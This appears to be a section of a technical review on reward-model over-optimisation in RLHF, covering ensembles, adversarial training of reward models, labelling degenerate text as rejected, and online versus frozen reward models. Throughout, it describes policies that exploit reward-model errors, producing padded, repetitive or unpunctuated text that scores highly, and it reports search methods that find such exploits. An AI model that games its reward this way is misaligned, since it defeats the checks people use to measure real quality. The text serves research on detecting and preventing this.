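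Both methods lose information about how good the best answers are. Kwa and colleagues give the example of a stock-trading program, which has no incentive to take huge gains or losses into account if its reward is capped. In chat, a cap can remove the difference in reward between a good answer and an excellent one. In Wang and colleagues' runs, bounded rewards delayed collapse but slightly lowered the style-corrected score.

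Some rewards add up several scores, such as one for accuracy and one for completeness. A limit on each score stops the policy from making up for wrong answers with ever more detail. Training software can enforce the limit by lowering a score's weight whenever its average gets too high. This deals with padding more directly than a KL penalty does, but it takes human ratings to find the point at which each score stops tracking quality, and that point may move when the other scores change.

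### Reward-model ensembles

An ensemble scores each answer with several reward models. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) describes three ways to combine the scores. Suppose three models give a piece of nonsense 0, 1 and 8:

- The mean is 3, so one bad model can still make the nonsense attractive.
- The worst-case method takes the lowest score, 0. It works as long as at least one model doesn't overrate the answer.
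- The uncertainty-weighted method subtracts a multiple of the variance from the mean. The variance here is about 12.7, so with a weight of 0.1 the result is about 1.7.

Unlike a cap, an ensemble can preserve the full reward for an excellent answer if its models give similar scores. But the worst-case method discards real improvements whenever one model scores them too low.

The reward models in an ensemble often make the same mistakes, however. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and Agarwal, 2023) found that ensembles reduced reward hacking, the exploitation of a reward model's errors, but did not eliminate it. Ensembles whose members were pretrained separately did better than those whose members differed only in fine-tuning, but they still shared some errors, and pretraining several models is far more expensive. A few hundred biased pairs in the preference data, like the ones in which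 Zhang and colleagues always preferred bold type, would probably mislead every member trained on them.

Running several full reward models multiplies the computation needed for scoring, so researchers have looked for lighter versions. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) used one 1.3-billion-parameter reward model with three output layers and reached a gold reward similar to that of three full models. In a review of this work, *UMM-RM* (2025) cites a study in which such shared-body ensembles protected less well than ones with small trainable additions throughout the network. The output layers of a shared body can differ only in how they use the same internal features, so an error in those features affects all of them.

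## Does it help to label degenerate text as rejected?

Caps, ensembles and tighter penalties limit how much a policy can gain from the reward model's mistakes. Developers can also try to correct the mistakes, by adding degenerate text to the preference data as rejected responses. The procedure is a loop:

1. Collect or make bad responses, preferably ones that the reward model scores highly.
2. Pair each one with an ordinary response to the same prompt, and mark the ordinary response as preferred.
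3. Retrain the reward model on the original comparisons plus the new pairs.
4. Train the policy again, against the new reward model.
5. Read its highest-scoring answers, look for the next exploit and return to the first step.

The kettle example shows why labelling degenerate text as rejected can work. Model A counted repeated words and model B didn't, but both fitted the original comparisons equally well. We can add a pair in which "Boil vinegar and water, then rinse" beats the vinegar nonsense. Model A scores the nonsense 4 points higher than the sensible answer, so its loss on the new pair is 4.02. Model B scores it 2 points lower, so its loss is 0.13, and training now favours B.

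### Why easy examples stop teaching

How much a pair changes the reward model depends on how wrong the current scores are. Write $\Delta$ for the preferred response's score minus the rejected one's. The slope of the Bradley-Terry loss is then

$$\frac{dL}{d\Delta} = -\sigma(-\Delta),$$

and its size sets how strongly the pair pushes the two scores apart.

| Score gap Δ | Gradient factor |
|---|---|
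| −4 | 0.98 |
| 0 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.12 |
| 4 | 0.018 |
| 6 | 0.0025 |

A thousand pairs with a score gap of 6 influence training roughly as much as five pairs with a gap of 0. Text that looks terrible to a person can therefore be useless as a training example. If the reward model already scores shuffled words 6 points below a real answer, more examples of shuffled words will hardly change it. The useful examples are bad responses that the current reward model scores above or close to good ones, and developers have to find new examples after each retraining.

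### Comparing the sources of bad examples

Rules are the easiest way to produce rejected examples. A program can shuffle an answer's words, cut off its ending or repeat one sentence fifty times, and the "rejected" label will almost always be right. But the program produces only the faults its author thought of. Answers to other prompts are also easy to get, but because they are fluent, they can train a reward model to detect irrelevance and not gibberish. Over-optimised policies produce text that has actually exploited a reward model, though the examples often follow a single template, like the Reddit policy's "stubbornly postponees". Adversarial search trains a separate model to write bad text that the reward model scores too highly, which takes much more computing.

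In *Adversarial Training of Reward Models* (2025), Bukharin, Qian and colleagues compared several of these sources. They used the gold-reward design, training 8-billion-parameter reward models on labels from a 70-billion-parameter gold reward model. An attack succeeded if the smaller model scored a response above another but the gold model ranked them in the opposite order. A stricter test also required the gold score to be far below the normal range.

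| Source of the bad response | Success | Success, strict test |
|---|---|---|
| Answer to another prompt | 0% | 0% |
| Ordinary answer rewritten in an odd style | 0% | 0% |
| Ordinary answer with synonyms swapped in | 18.8% | 0% |
| Over-optimised policy | 7.6% | 1.3% |
| Adversarial search | 100% | 100% |

The figure for the over-optimised policy is surprisingly low, since its outputs should be full of exploits. The researchers had trained it for three times the number of steps that gave the best results, but it still often wrote good answers with minor quirks, such as too much formatting. A longer run would presumably have produced worse text. Still, marking every output from a failing run as rejected could add many wrong labels to the data.

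### How adversarial search finds overrated text

The search needs two reward models: the target, with score $R_1$, and a second one, with score $R_2$, that has different weaknesses. Bukharin and colleagues put both on a common scale, then used reinforcement learning to train a language model to maximise

$$R_{\text{adv}} = \begin{cases} R_1 - \lambda R_2 & \text{if } R_1 > T(x), \\ R_1 - C & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

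The threshold $T(x)$ is the target's average score for ordinary answers to the prompt, and the constant $C$ ensures that text scoring below $T(x)$ always ranks worse than text that reaches it. The search therefore rewards text that the target scores above average and the second model scores very low.

The results depend heavily on the weight λ, which the researchers set between 8 and 12. Suppose a nonsense answer scores 1 with the target and −2 with the second model, while an excellent answer scores 5 and 2. With λ at 1, both get 3 points, because the two models' scores differ by the same amount. With λ at 10, the nonsense gets 21 points and the excellent answer −15. When the researchers gave the two models equal weight, strict success on the training prompts fell from 93% to 16%. Without the threshold it fell to zero, presumably because the search then ended on text that both models scored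 badly.

They also attacked three leading reward models of the time, and human judges checked 50 samples for each method.

| Target reward model | Bad text it overrated | Success according to human judges |
|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | Answers that just repeat the prompt | 100% |
| Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B-Reward | Long answers with gibberish in the middle | 83% |
| Nemotron-4-340B-Reward | Answers without punctuation | 79% |

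Even the largest model, with 340 billion parameters, gave high scores to unpunctuated text. The weaknesses also differed from model to model. Attacks on the Skywork model transferred weakly to the others, and attacks on the two Nemotron models didn't transfer between them at all. A list of bad examples collected from one reward model may therefore do little to improve another.

### Training on the attacks

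Bukharin and colleagues built the new pairs without human labelling. They kept only attacks that scored above the threshold and on which the two models disagreed unusually strongly. Each attack became the rejected response in a pair, and the preferred response was an ordinary answer that scored above average on the same prompt.

The labels rest on the assumption that strong disagreement means bad text. The researchers checked this against the gold reward. Among ordinary answers, disagreement had almost no relation to quality (a correlation of −0.05), but among the attacks, higher disagreement went with lower quality (−0.70). The result for ordinary answers also suggests a weakness in ensembles that subtract a penalty for disagreement, because on those answers the penalty would be mostly noise.

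The researchers added about 1,000 such pairs to the original comparisons and retrained the reward model from scratch. Then they attacked the new model and repeated the process. After two rounds, their search no longer succeeded.

Policies trained against the hardened reward model stayed better than the initial model for two to three times as many steps as those trained against an ordinary one, as judged by two language models and a separate reward model. The paper's introduction gives only the threefold figure. But in the gold-reward experiment, the best quality reached during training improved only slightly. Accuracy on RewardBench, a standard test of how often a reward model picks the better of two answers, rose only from 83.3% to 84.0%.

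Adversarial training therefore delayed the decline more than it raised the peak. The delay is useful when developers can't tell exactly when to stop training, but less useful when they can already identify the best saved model with a reliable judge. Adversarial training also tripled GPU time, from 224 to 672 hours. The runs were short, with an ordinary run on real data peaking after about 80 steps. They trained 8-billion-parameter policies using an algorithm that, unlike PPO, has no value model.

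### Irrelevant answers, edited answers and guided decoding

Three other methods avoid training an adversarial policy. *RRM* (robust reward model; Liu, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) reuses answers already in the preference data. It pairs a prompt's own answers with answers to other prompts and always labels the relevant one as preferred. It also pairs two irrelevant answers under the same prompt and labels them a tie. If a reward model scores one bread recipe above another as an answer to a question about taxes, the difference must come from something like length or bold type.

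This produces 14 new pairs for every original one, and most of them are too easy. The researchers ran their first reward model on half of the new pairs and kept only those where its predicted probability differed from the label by at least 0.2. This error is the same quantity as the gradient factor above, so the filter removes the pairs that would have had little influence. It kept roughly 1.7 million of 4.9 million pairs.

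They tested the result with Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which trains a policy directly on preference pairs without a reinforcement learning loop. When the new reward model chose the pairs, the policy beat GPT-4's answers 52.5% of the time after correcting for length, compared with 33.5% when the original reward model chose them. The average answer also shrank from 2,416 to 1,723 characters. Leaving out the ties lowered the win rate by less than a percentage point.

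Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, use a language model to edit answers. It first lists the qualities that matter for a question, such as accuracy or relevance. Then it rewrites an answer to make it worse or better in one of them, while changing as little else as possible. A worsened answer becomes a rejected response, and the original of an improved answer does too. The method also includes tied pairs under irrelevant questions, for which the loss is

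$$L_{\text{tie}} = -\tfrac{1}{2}\big[\log\sigma(\Delta) + \log\sigma(-\Delta)\big].$$

This loss is smallest when the two scores are equal, and its gradient factor approaches 0.5 as the gap widens. Tied pairs therefore have the most influence when something irrelevant leads the reward model to score the two responses far apart. Here, every version with ties was more robust than the version without them.

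Pathmanathan and Huang (2025), in *Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself*, use the reward model to guide the generation of its own counterexamples. To produce a bad answer that the reward model overrates, they start with a policy trained on reversed preferences. At each position, they take the policy's most probable next tokens and choose among them largely by how high the reward model scores them. To produce a good answer that the reward model underrates, they start with a normal policy and choose tokens that the reward model scores low. They keep a variant only if the reward model ranks the pair in the wrong order.

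| | RRM | Causal rubrics | Self-correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rejected responses | Answers to other prompts | Mainly answers made worse in one respect | Bad answers steered towards a high score |
| Added data | About 1.7 million pairs, on top of 700,000 | Only pairs the first reward model got wrong or was unsure of | 4,000 to 7,000 pairs, about 10% of the original data |
| Reward-model accuracy | 80.6% to 84.2% on RewardBench | 81.2% to 87.8% on RewardBench | 63.3% to 62.7% and 68.8% to 67.0% on two other test sets |
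| Policy tests | DPO, best of up to 64 | Best of up to 32 | PPO, DPO, best of 16 |

The accuracy figures in different columns come from different data, so they can't be compared. But Srivastava and colleagues also trained an RRM on their own data, and it reached 82.5%, compared with 87.8% for their own method. Accuracy also fell in some categories despite the higher averages. RRM raised accuracy on difficult chat comparisons from 51.5% to 65.6% but lowered it on reasoning from 94.6% to 90.6%.

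Pathmanathan and Huang wanted their reward model to cope better with altered text, not to be more accurate on ordinary text. Its small drops in accuracy on ordinary text could be due to chance, since each data set had only 512 test examples. When they padded, misspelt or repeated parts of the test answers, the retrained model lost less accuracy on average than the original or an RRM, though it did slightly worse when harmful words were in capitals.

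None of the three studies properly tests whether the retrained reward model would remain reliable during a long PPO run. Even best-of-64 sampling has a KL divergence of only about 3.2 nats from the original policy, according to the formula for best-of-n sampling. Pathmanathan and Huang did use PPO, and their policy wrote less harmful answers that were about as readable as before. However, they stopped the run early, before much over-optimisation was likely.

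### Penalties for faults that a program can detect

Developers don't need to teach the reward model to recognise a fault that a program can detect. In *Increasing the Difficulty of Automatically Generated Questions via Reinforcement Learning*, Thorne, Robinson and colleagues (2024) trained a 7-billion-parameter policy with PPO to write hard reading-comprehension questions. Each output had to contain a question and its answer in a fixed format, and the answer had to occur exactly once in the passage. Early runs were often unstable or produced many outputs that broke these rules, so the researchers changed the reward $R$ of a malformed output to $-|R|$.

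A malformed question with a score of 3 now receives −3, so the penalty is largest where the reward model most overrates the output. The researchers preferred this scaling to a fixed penalty because they considered a hard-coded value a source of instability. But the rule doesn't change negative scores and barely changes scores near zero, so a malformed question with a score of −0.1 still ranks above a well-formed one with −1. The fixed score of −1 for unfinished summaries had a similar problem.

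The share of valid questions rose from 49% for the supervised model to 54% after PPO. The study reports no PPO run without the rule, so it is unclear how much the rule contributed. The most common remaining fault was a question that the passage couldn't answer, which a format check can't detect.

Kutalev and Markoff (2024), in *Investigating on RLHF methodology*, removed repetition by training the policy directly on bad examples, without a reward model. They searched their archive for answers that repeated a passage many times, or kept repeating one until they reached the length limit, and paired each with a clean answer to the same prompt. They kept about 7,000 of about 40,000 pairs, choosing those in which their 7-billion-parameter model could plausibly have written both answers. They trained that model on these pairs with DPO, and did the same for a 29-billion-parameter model with about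 6,000 pairs. The table gives rates on prompts that tend to cause repetition.

| Model | Repetition before | Repetition after | Endless loops before | Endless loops after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | 11.7% | 3.55% | 2.19% | 0.42% |
| 29B | 20.43% | 8.71% | 9.41% | 2.42% |

This is the clearest success for labelled bad examples, but it is also one of the easiest cases, because the fault is simple to define, the examples came from the developers' own models, and the developers did not later optimise the policy against a score that could reward a new fault. The larger model still repeated itself on nearly 9% of these prompts.

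### When the automatic label is wrong

All these methods rely on a program or a model to identify the worse response, which it can't always do. A joke written for one prompt may be a good answer to another prompt that asks for a joke, but RRM would still label it as rejected. In the attack experiment, human judges didn't confirm about a fifth of the attacks for the two Nemotron models, so some automatic labels for such pairs would have been wrong or doubtful.

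Keeping only the pairs where the reward model's ranking contradicts the label raises the share of wrong labels. Suppose a program creates 10,000 pairs and mislabels 2% of them, and the reward model ranks 95% of all pairs correctly. The filter then keeps 490 correctly labeled pairs that the reward model ranks incorrectly and 190 mislabeled pairs, so wrong labels make up 28% of the data instead of 2%. These mislabeled pairs also have a large gradient factor.

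Human labels have the same problem. When Kutalev and Markoff looked closely at pairs where their reward model contradicted the human label, many of the labels turned out to be wrong. People should therefore check at least a sample of the filtered pairs before training.

### An exploit returns in a slightly different form

Labelling one exploit as rejected may still leave similar exploits with high scores. Suppose a third kettle model, C, counts each useful word unless it repeats the word just before it. It gives "Vinegar vinegar vinegar vinegar rinse rinse rinse rinse" only 2 points, so it fits the new pair as well as model B does. But it gives "Vinegar rinse vinegar rinse vinegar rinse vinegar rinse" 8 points, and a policy trained against it would soon write that instead.

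The writer Gwern Branwen seems to have run into this problem with music. In *Preference learning for ABC music generation* (2019), he modified the code OpenAI released for training GPT-2 on human preferences to generate tunes in ABC notation, which represents music as plain text. In his write-up of the project, *GPT-2 preference learning*, he reports that the method seemed to work better for music than for poetry.

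He described a further attempt in a LessWrong discussion, *on learning to summarize*. He had deliberately let the policy's KL divergence go high to see which adversarial tunes it would find, hoping that labelling them would improve the reward model. This didn't seem to work, because the policy just found slightly different ones.

This is a brief recollection without counts or a control run, so it is much weaker evidence than Bukharin and colleagues' experiments. The set-ups also differed in ways that could explain the opposite results. Gwern's project used GPT-2, which is much weaker than the 8-billion-parameter models of 2025 and may learn an example's surface features without learning the general fault. The project also generated tunes without prompts, so one policy would tend to return to one kind of exploit. The adversarial search covered many prompts and used a second reward model to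 confirm that the text was bad.

But the adversarial-training results show signs of the problem that Gwern described. Adding more than about 1,000 attack pairs made the final policy worse, and the researchers suspect that the reward model overfitted to the attacks because they were too similar. They stopped after two rounds because their search no longer succeeded, but a different search might still find exploits. Their search also can't find text that both reward models overrate.

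On the present evidence, labelling degenerate text as rejected is worthwhile when developers can define the specific fault. A varied set of attacks can also delay over-optimisation, but a fixed list of examples hasn't been shown to prevent it.

Another option is to renew the counterexamples continuously. In *Generative Adversarial Post-Training Mitigates Reward Hacking in Live Human-AI Music Interaction* (conference presentation, 2026), Wu, Brade and colleagues add an adversarial reward that changes during training. In the usual adversarial design, a second network learns to distinguish the policy's outputs from real data, so any new exploit soon becomes a negative example. Ordinary reinforcement learning produced an accompaniment model whose chords fitted the melody but lacked variety. With the adversarial reward, the chords still fitted and variety returned to nearly the level of the training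 data. However, such a reward favours outputs that resemble existing music, so like the KL penalty it may discourage unusual outputs that are good.

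## What goes wrong when the reward model is trained once and frozen?

A frozen reward model learns only from comparisons made before the policy changed. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) was an early test of whether that matters, using video games and simulated robots. The reward model and the policy were trained side by side. People compared pairs of one- to two-second clips of the policy playing a game or moving a robot, and the reward model kept learning from these comparisons while the policy learned from the reward model's scores. Labelling was fastest at the start and then slowed, so the reward model was useful early but could still adapt when the policy reached new situations.

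In one ablation (a test that removes part of a method), the researchers gathered comparisons only at the start of training. A program labeled each comparison by checking which clip had the higher true score, so human error couldn't explain the result. The robotics tests used 700 labels and averaged five runs. The Atari tests used 5,500 labels, or 5,000 for the version with only early labels, and averaged three runs.

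The policies trained on early comparisons did poorly. In Pong, where each player tries to hit a ball past the other's paddle, the policy sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, and it played extremely long rallies that repeated the same sequence of events. Christiano and colleagues' explanation is that the policy meets different situations as it learns, so a reward model trained on early play captures only part of the true reward. The early Pong clips presumably showed a nearly random player who often missed the ball and rarely scored. A reward model trained on those clips would learn that missing is bad but would learn very little about scoring.

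The same thing can happen with text, because a language policy also moves away from the behaviour that people labelled. But the problem is probably less severe than in the games. The game policies started from random behaviour, so the early clips contained almost no competent play, whereas a supervised language model already writes usable answers for people to compare. The game policies also had no KL penalty to keep them near the labelled behaviour. The games' reward models learned only from the labelled clips, whereas a language reward model starts from a network trained on a large amount of text.

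### The same comparison with text

Ziegler and colleagues repeated the comparison with GPT-2. In the offline arm, labellers saw only samples from the original language model. In the online arm, they also judged samples from the current policy throughout training. The number of labels due before episode $n$ was

$$\ell(n) = N_0 + (N - N_0)\left[1 - \left(1 - \frac{n}{T}\right)^2\right],$$

where $N_0$ is the number of labels collected before training, $N$ is the final total and $T$ is the length of the run, 2 million episodes. Halfway through, the term in square brackets is $1 - 0.25 = 0.75$, so three quarters of the additional labels are due. With 10,000 initial labels and 60,000 in total, for example, 47,500 would be due by then. The last quarter of the run gets only about 6% of the additional labels, even though the policy is usually furthest from the original model at that stage.

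Training paused whenever the labellers fell behind. The researchers retrained the reward model 19 times during the run, after every fixed number of new labels. Each time, they started from the original language model and made one pass over all the labels collected so far.

| Task | Labels in each arm | Online policy preferred | Offline policy preferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive continuations | 5,000 | 50% | 50% |
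| Descriptive continuations | 5,000 | 52% | 48% |
| Reddit summaries | 60,000 | 64% | 36% |
| News summaries | 60,000 | 65% | 35% |

Fresh labels made no clear difference to the style tasks but seemed to help with summaries. On Reddit posts, the online policy, which was trained with fresh labels, beat the offline one 64% of the time (the paper's introduction gives 71%). Each comparison used 1,024 texts, so the choice of texts adds only a few points of error. Variation between training runs is a bigger concern. The online Reddit policy trained with 60,000 labels beat the one trained with 30,000 only 40% of the time, although more labels should have helped. That result is 10 points from an even split, and the 64% win rate is only 14 points from one.

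Ziegler and colleagues suggest that the style tasks needed very little data. Pretrained language models can learn to recognise positive text from a few examples, and 5,000 labels worked about as well as 20,000. The early labels also probably remained relevant, because the continuations were only 24 tokens long and the KL controller kept the policies within about 10 nats of the original model.

Summaries are harder to judge because the reward model has to check them against the source. The offline policy's summaries were often inaccurate. When a policy changes how it summarises, it can make new kinds of mistakes that comparisons of the original model's summaries may not cover. The online policies were more accurate mainly because they copied whole sentences from the source. Labellers can also check copied sentences easily, so some of the online policies' advantage may come from labellers taking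 shortcuts.

### Three meanings of "online"

People call training "online" when it includes any of three ingredients:

- The policy trains on responses that it has just written. PPO always works this way, even with a frozen reward model.
- People or a gold model label the current policy's responses, and the reward model learns from these new labels.
- The reference model moves, so the KL penalty measures distance from a recent policy instead of the supervised model.

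Tang, Guo and colleagues tested sampling from the current policy without new labels (*Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*, 2024). Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama moved the reference model and retrained the reward model on old labels (*Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, 2025).

| Set-up | Samples from the current policy | New labels | Moving reference model |
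|---|---|---|---|
| DPO on a fixed set of pairs | No | No | No |
| PPO with a frozen reward model | Yes | No | No |
| Ziegler and colleagues, online | Yes | Yes | No |
| Tang and colleagues, online | Yes | No | No |
| Ackermann and colleagues | Yes | No | Yes |

### What sampling from the current policy explains

Tang and colleagues at Google DeepMind compared an offline and an online arm using the same labels, which came from an 11-billion-parameter gold model. In the offline arm, they trained a policy directly on the labelled pairs. In the online arm, they used the same pairs to train a 770-million-parameter preference model, which predicts the better of two responses, and then froze it. The online policy generated two responses to each prompt, and the frozen model picked the winner. Both arms used the same fixed reference model and the same loss, IPO, a relative of DPO.

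The online arm therefore had no extra information about the gold model's preferences, yet it generally did better at a given KL divergence. It also reached a higher peak on all four data sets, although the difference was small on two of them. This suggests that sampling from the current policy can improve results even with the same labels.

The timing of the training responses seems to matter, because a policy learns most from responses that it might write at that moment. To test whether the online policy did better because it saw a wider range of responses, the researchers saved all the pairs from the online run, shuffled them and trained a new policy on them. On most data sets this policy did little better than the ordinary offline one, although on chatbot conversations it came close to the online policy. Light shuffling did no harm, so the responses can be slightly out of date.

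New labels can also be of little use if they are for the wrong responses. Tang and colleagues took pairs of responses from a fully trained online policy, labelled them with the gold model and trained a policy on them offline. The responses were much better than those in the original data, but the resulting policy was only slightly better than the supervised model. Pairs with at least one response from the supervised model worked better. This experiment trained the policy directly on the pairs, so it doesn't show how much the same labels would improve a reward model.

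Sampling from the current policy did not prevent over-optimisation, and performance in both arms eventually declined. As the online policy moved away from the original data, the frozen preference model's rankings of the policy's responses matched the gold model's less and less often. Better sampling can't correct those errors, because the same frozen model ranks every new response.

The study is now mainly of historical interest, since it used T5 models that were not state of the art even in 2024. It also didn't test PPO, which has no natural offline version. With a simpler loss that only imitates the winning response, shuffled online data worked about as well as online training, so how much timing matters depends on the loss. Increasing the policy from 770 million to 11 billion parameters narrowed the gap between ordinary offline and online training only slowly.

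### Reweighting old labels

Ackermann and colleagues tried to keep the reward model up to date without new labels. Their method gives more weight to old pairs that the current policy would be likely to write. If $\pi_{\text{SFT}}$ is the supervised model that wrote the pairs and $\pi$ is the current policy, the weight of a pair is

$$w = \frac{\pi(y_w\mid x)\,\pi(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{SFT}}(y_w\mid x)\,\pi_{\text{SFT}}(y_l\mid x)}.$$

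If the policy has made one response three times as likely and the other twice as likely, the pair counts six times as much in the reward model's loss. This reweighting can help because a reward model with limited capacity can't be accurate everywhere. In a small two-dimensional example, the reward model had only four hidden units and couldn't fit the whole reward function. Reweighting made it more accurate near the current policy, and after three rounds the policy was close to optimal. Ordinary PPO stopped improving much earlier.

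In the language-model experiments, the reward model was retrained after every 100,000 training samples. Each time, the latest policy became the new reference model and the value model was reset. An 8-billion-parameter gold reward model supplied the labels and was used to measure how often each policy's answers beat the reference answers in the data set.

| Policy | Task | PPO | Full method, three stages | Gain in points |
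|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B | Reddit summaries | 62.9% | 73.6% | 10.7 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | Reddit summaries | 80.5% | 89.6% | 9.1 |
| Pythia 2.8B | Reddit summaries | 47.3% | 75.4% | 28.1 |
| Pythia 6.9B | Reddit summaries | 64.9% (GRPO) | 79.8% | 14.9 |
| Pythia 1B | Short chat answers | 21.3% | 24.5% | 3.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | Short chat answers | 66.1% | 69.5% | 3.4 |

The method beat PPO or GRPO in every row, but the gains show no clear trend with model size. Only the first row averages several runs. The 28-point gain is probably partly due to a weak baseline, since PPO did worse with the 2.8B model than with the 1B model and the researchers hadn't tuned β for it.

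The reweighting itself may have contributed little. Exact weights vary enormously, so the researchers flattened them, mainly by raising them to the power of 0.001. With their settings, a pair that has become a million times less likely still has a weight of about 0.986, and no weight can exceed 1.0023. The reward model therefore learned from almost the same data with almost the same weights.

### Why weights can't replace missing comparisons

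In the kettle example, no reweighting of the labelled answers can favour model B over model A. Model A counted repeated words and model B didn't, but both gave each labelled answer the same score. Favouring B requires a comparison that includes text like the vinegar nonsense.

In theory, the supervised model gives every answer some probability, so a large enough data set would include the nonsense. Ackermann and colleagues prove that, with enough pairs, the reweighted reward model approaches the best one available for the current policy. But the bound on its error is proportional to the largest weight and roughly inversely proportional to the square root of the number of pairs, so if the largest weight doubles, the same guarantee requires about four times as many pairs.

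Those weights quickly become impractical. A typical answer from a policy at a KL divergence of 10 nats is about 22,000 times as likely under the policy as under the supervised model. A pair of such answers would need a weight of nearly 500 million. The supervised model would almost never have written such a pair, and the dataset had only about 278,000 pairs. Flattening the weights keeps training stable but loses most of the correction.

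### What happens when the reference model moves

In a single-run ablation with the 1B model, ordinary PPO won 59.6% of comparisons. Updating the reference model while keeping the original reward model raised the win rate to 67.5%, and the full method reached 71.7%. Updating the reference model alone gave about two thirds of the total gain.

The formula for the ideal policy helps explain why. Suppose that training reaches the ideal policy at each stage, and that stage $i$ uses a reward model with scores $r_i$. If the reference model then moves to the latest policy, the ideal policy after $m$ stages is

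$$\pi_m(y) \propto \pi_{\text{SFT}}(y)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{r_1(y)+r_2(y)+\dots+r_m(y)}{\beta}\right).$$

A frozen reward model gives each response the same score at every stage, so $m$ stages at β have the same ideal policy as one stage at $\beta/m$. Moving the reference model between stages therefore weakens the KL penalty. In the earlier example with a plain answer, a good answer and an overrated glitch, the ideal policy at β = 2 produces the glitch 0.5% of the time after one stage, 20.3% after two and 99.8% after four.

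The usual KL measurement, taken from the current reference model, can understate this drift. After two stages, the ideal policy has a KL divergence of 1.42 nats from the original model but only 0.59 nats from the new reference. Developers who change the reference should therefore also track the divergence from the original model.

Retraining the reward model between stages makes the drift less dangerous if the new model makes different mistakes. An improvement that all $m$ reward models score highly counts $m$ times in the sum, while an error that only one of them makes counts once. This may explain why the full method did better than moving the reference alone, even with nearly equal weights. The ablations don't include retraining with exactly equal weights, so they can't confirm or rule out this explanation.

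PPO doesn't reach the ideal policy at each stage, so a moving reference may also have effects that the formula misses. When the researchers lowered β in ordinary PPO, the gold score improved but didn't match that of the full method. They also point out that ProRL, a 2025 method for training reasoning models, moves the reference in the same way under the name "reference resets".

### Why teams still freeze reward models

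New labels take time and money. Christiano and colleagues estimated that a day of Atari training cost about $25 in computing, while 5,000 labels took roughly five hours of work, or about $36 at the US minimum wage. Their contractors needed only three to five seconds per comparison, but reading two long answers takes much longer. Reusing old labels is easier to do during a training run. Ackermann and colleagues' three-stage method needed no labellers during training and took 653 minutes on eight GPUs, compared with 549 for ordinary PPO.

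Live labelling also creates delays. Ziegler and colleagues tried to keep at least 1,000 requests waiting with their labelling company so that training wouldn't stop. The company had to check its workers as the labels came in, and by the time it identified a poor labeller, the reward model might already have been trained on some of that person's labels. The researchers often noticed drops in label quality only after a run had finished.

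A frozen reward model makes experiments easier to repeat. Researchers can change β or the random seed and rerun PPO with the same scoring rule. With live labels, each run produces its own data, and repeating it means paying people to label again. Ziegler and colleagues found their online system hard to debug because a fault in data collection, reward-model training or PPO could break the whole run. They often switched to an offline set-up to find the problem.

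Public data sets also make it more likely that a reward model will be frozen. They contain fixed pairs of responses, so a research group without its own labellers can train a reward model once but can't get labels for its new policy's outputs. Ziegler and colleagues' public code covers only the offline case. Reweighting public data is difficult because it requires the probability of each response under the model that wrote it, which the group may not have.

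Ziegler and colleagues planned to collect future labels in batches and update the reward model between runs instead of during them. This leaves time to check the labels and keeps the software simple, but the reward model can still become outdated within each run.

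## How much does live feedback repair, and what does it break?

Fresh labels let people judge the policy's newest mistakes. The 2017 and 2019 experiments suggested that this matters most when the policy's outputs move far from the ones people first judged.

Anthropic adopted the idea early for a general assistant. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) regularly collected comparisons of their newest policies' answers and retrained the reward model on them to fix its unreliable judgement of high-scoring answers. As Chaudhari and colleagues explain, the first comparisons come from the initial model, whose answers mostly earn low scores, so the reward model gets little data on what separates a good answer from an excellent one. In a controlled comparison of two 52-billion-parameter policies, trained with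 identical settings and equal amounts of preference data, crowdworkers preferred the one whose data included comparisons of newer policies' answers.

Meta did the same on a larger scale for *Llama 2* (Touvron, Martin and colleagues, 2023), collecting more than 1.4 million comparisons in batches. For each batch, the latest chat models wrote new answers for people to compare. Meta trained five versions of the policy. At first it only sampled several answers per prompt and fine-tuned on the one with the highest score, and it added PPO after the fourth version. The third version learned only from the second version's samples and became worse at writing rhymes. Adding the best samples from all earlier versions solved the problem, though the paper gives no figures.

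*RLHF Workflow* (Dong, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) cites both projects as evidence that repeated labelling greatly improves a model, but notes that the data and training details aren't fully public. Each new Llama version had more labels than the last, so we can't tell how much of its improvement came from the labels being fresh.

### Four rounds against a gold reward

Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, tested iterated RLHF with a 7-billion-parameter gold reward model in place of people. In each of four rounds, the latest policy answered 1,000 instructions twice and the gold model labelled the pairs. The researchers then trained a new proxy reward model and ran 6,000 steps of PPO. The policy had 410 million parameters and the proxies 70 or 160 million. With β at 0.0001, the KL penalty for a divergence of 200 nats was only 0.02 points of reward,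 so it did little to prevent over-optimisation.

The researchers compared several ways of carrying information from one round to the next.

| Choice | Options | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Preference data | Latest round only, a fixed-size sample from all rounds, or everything | Everything worked best |
| Reward model | Latest only, mean score of all, lowest score of all, or one model with averaged parameters | Little difference at 70M; the mean and lowest scores improved most at 160M |
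| Policy's starting point | Supervised model, latest policy, or a mixture of the last starting point and the latest policy | The supervised model was the most reliable |

In the first round, the gold reward fell below zero once the policy had moved more than about 200 nats. By the fourth round, it stayed positive at those distances if the policy restarted from the supervised model each time. The gap between the proxy and gold rewards narrowed from round to round, but most methods gained little after the third round. Some over-optimisation remained under every combination.

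Fresh labels helped even when the amount of data stayed the same. One version trained each reward model on only the latest 1,000 instructions, the same number as in the first round, and restarted from the same supervised model. Its fourth-round policy did much better than its first-round one. Using all the labels helped further, but by the fourth round the reward model had four times as much data, which by itself reduces over-optimisation.

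A better reward model did not repair a policy that had already gone wrong. When Wolf and colleagues continued training from the latest policy instead of restarting, the average gold reward never rose above zero in the third and fourth rounds. They attribute this to falling entropy, which leaves the policy with little variety in its outputs to learn from. Mixing the policy's parameters with those of its last starting point improved results steadily on average but did not recover the worst runs.

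These were very small models, and the first reward model was probably poor. Gao and colleagues found that proxy reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance. Large developers start with far better reward models and may gain less from each round.
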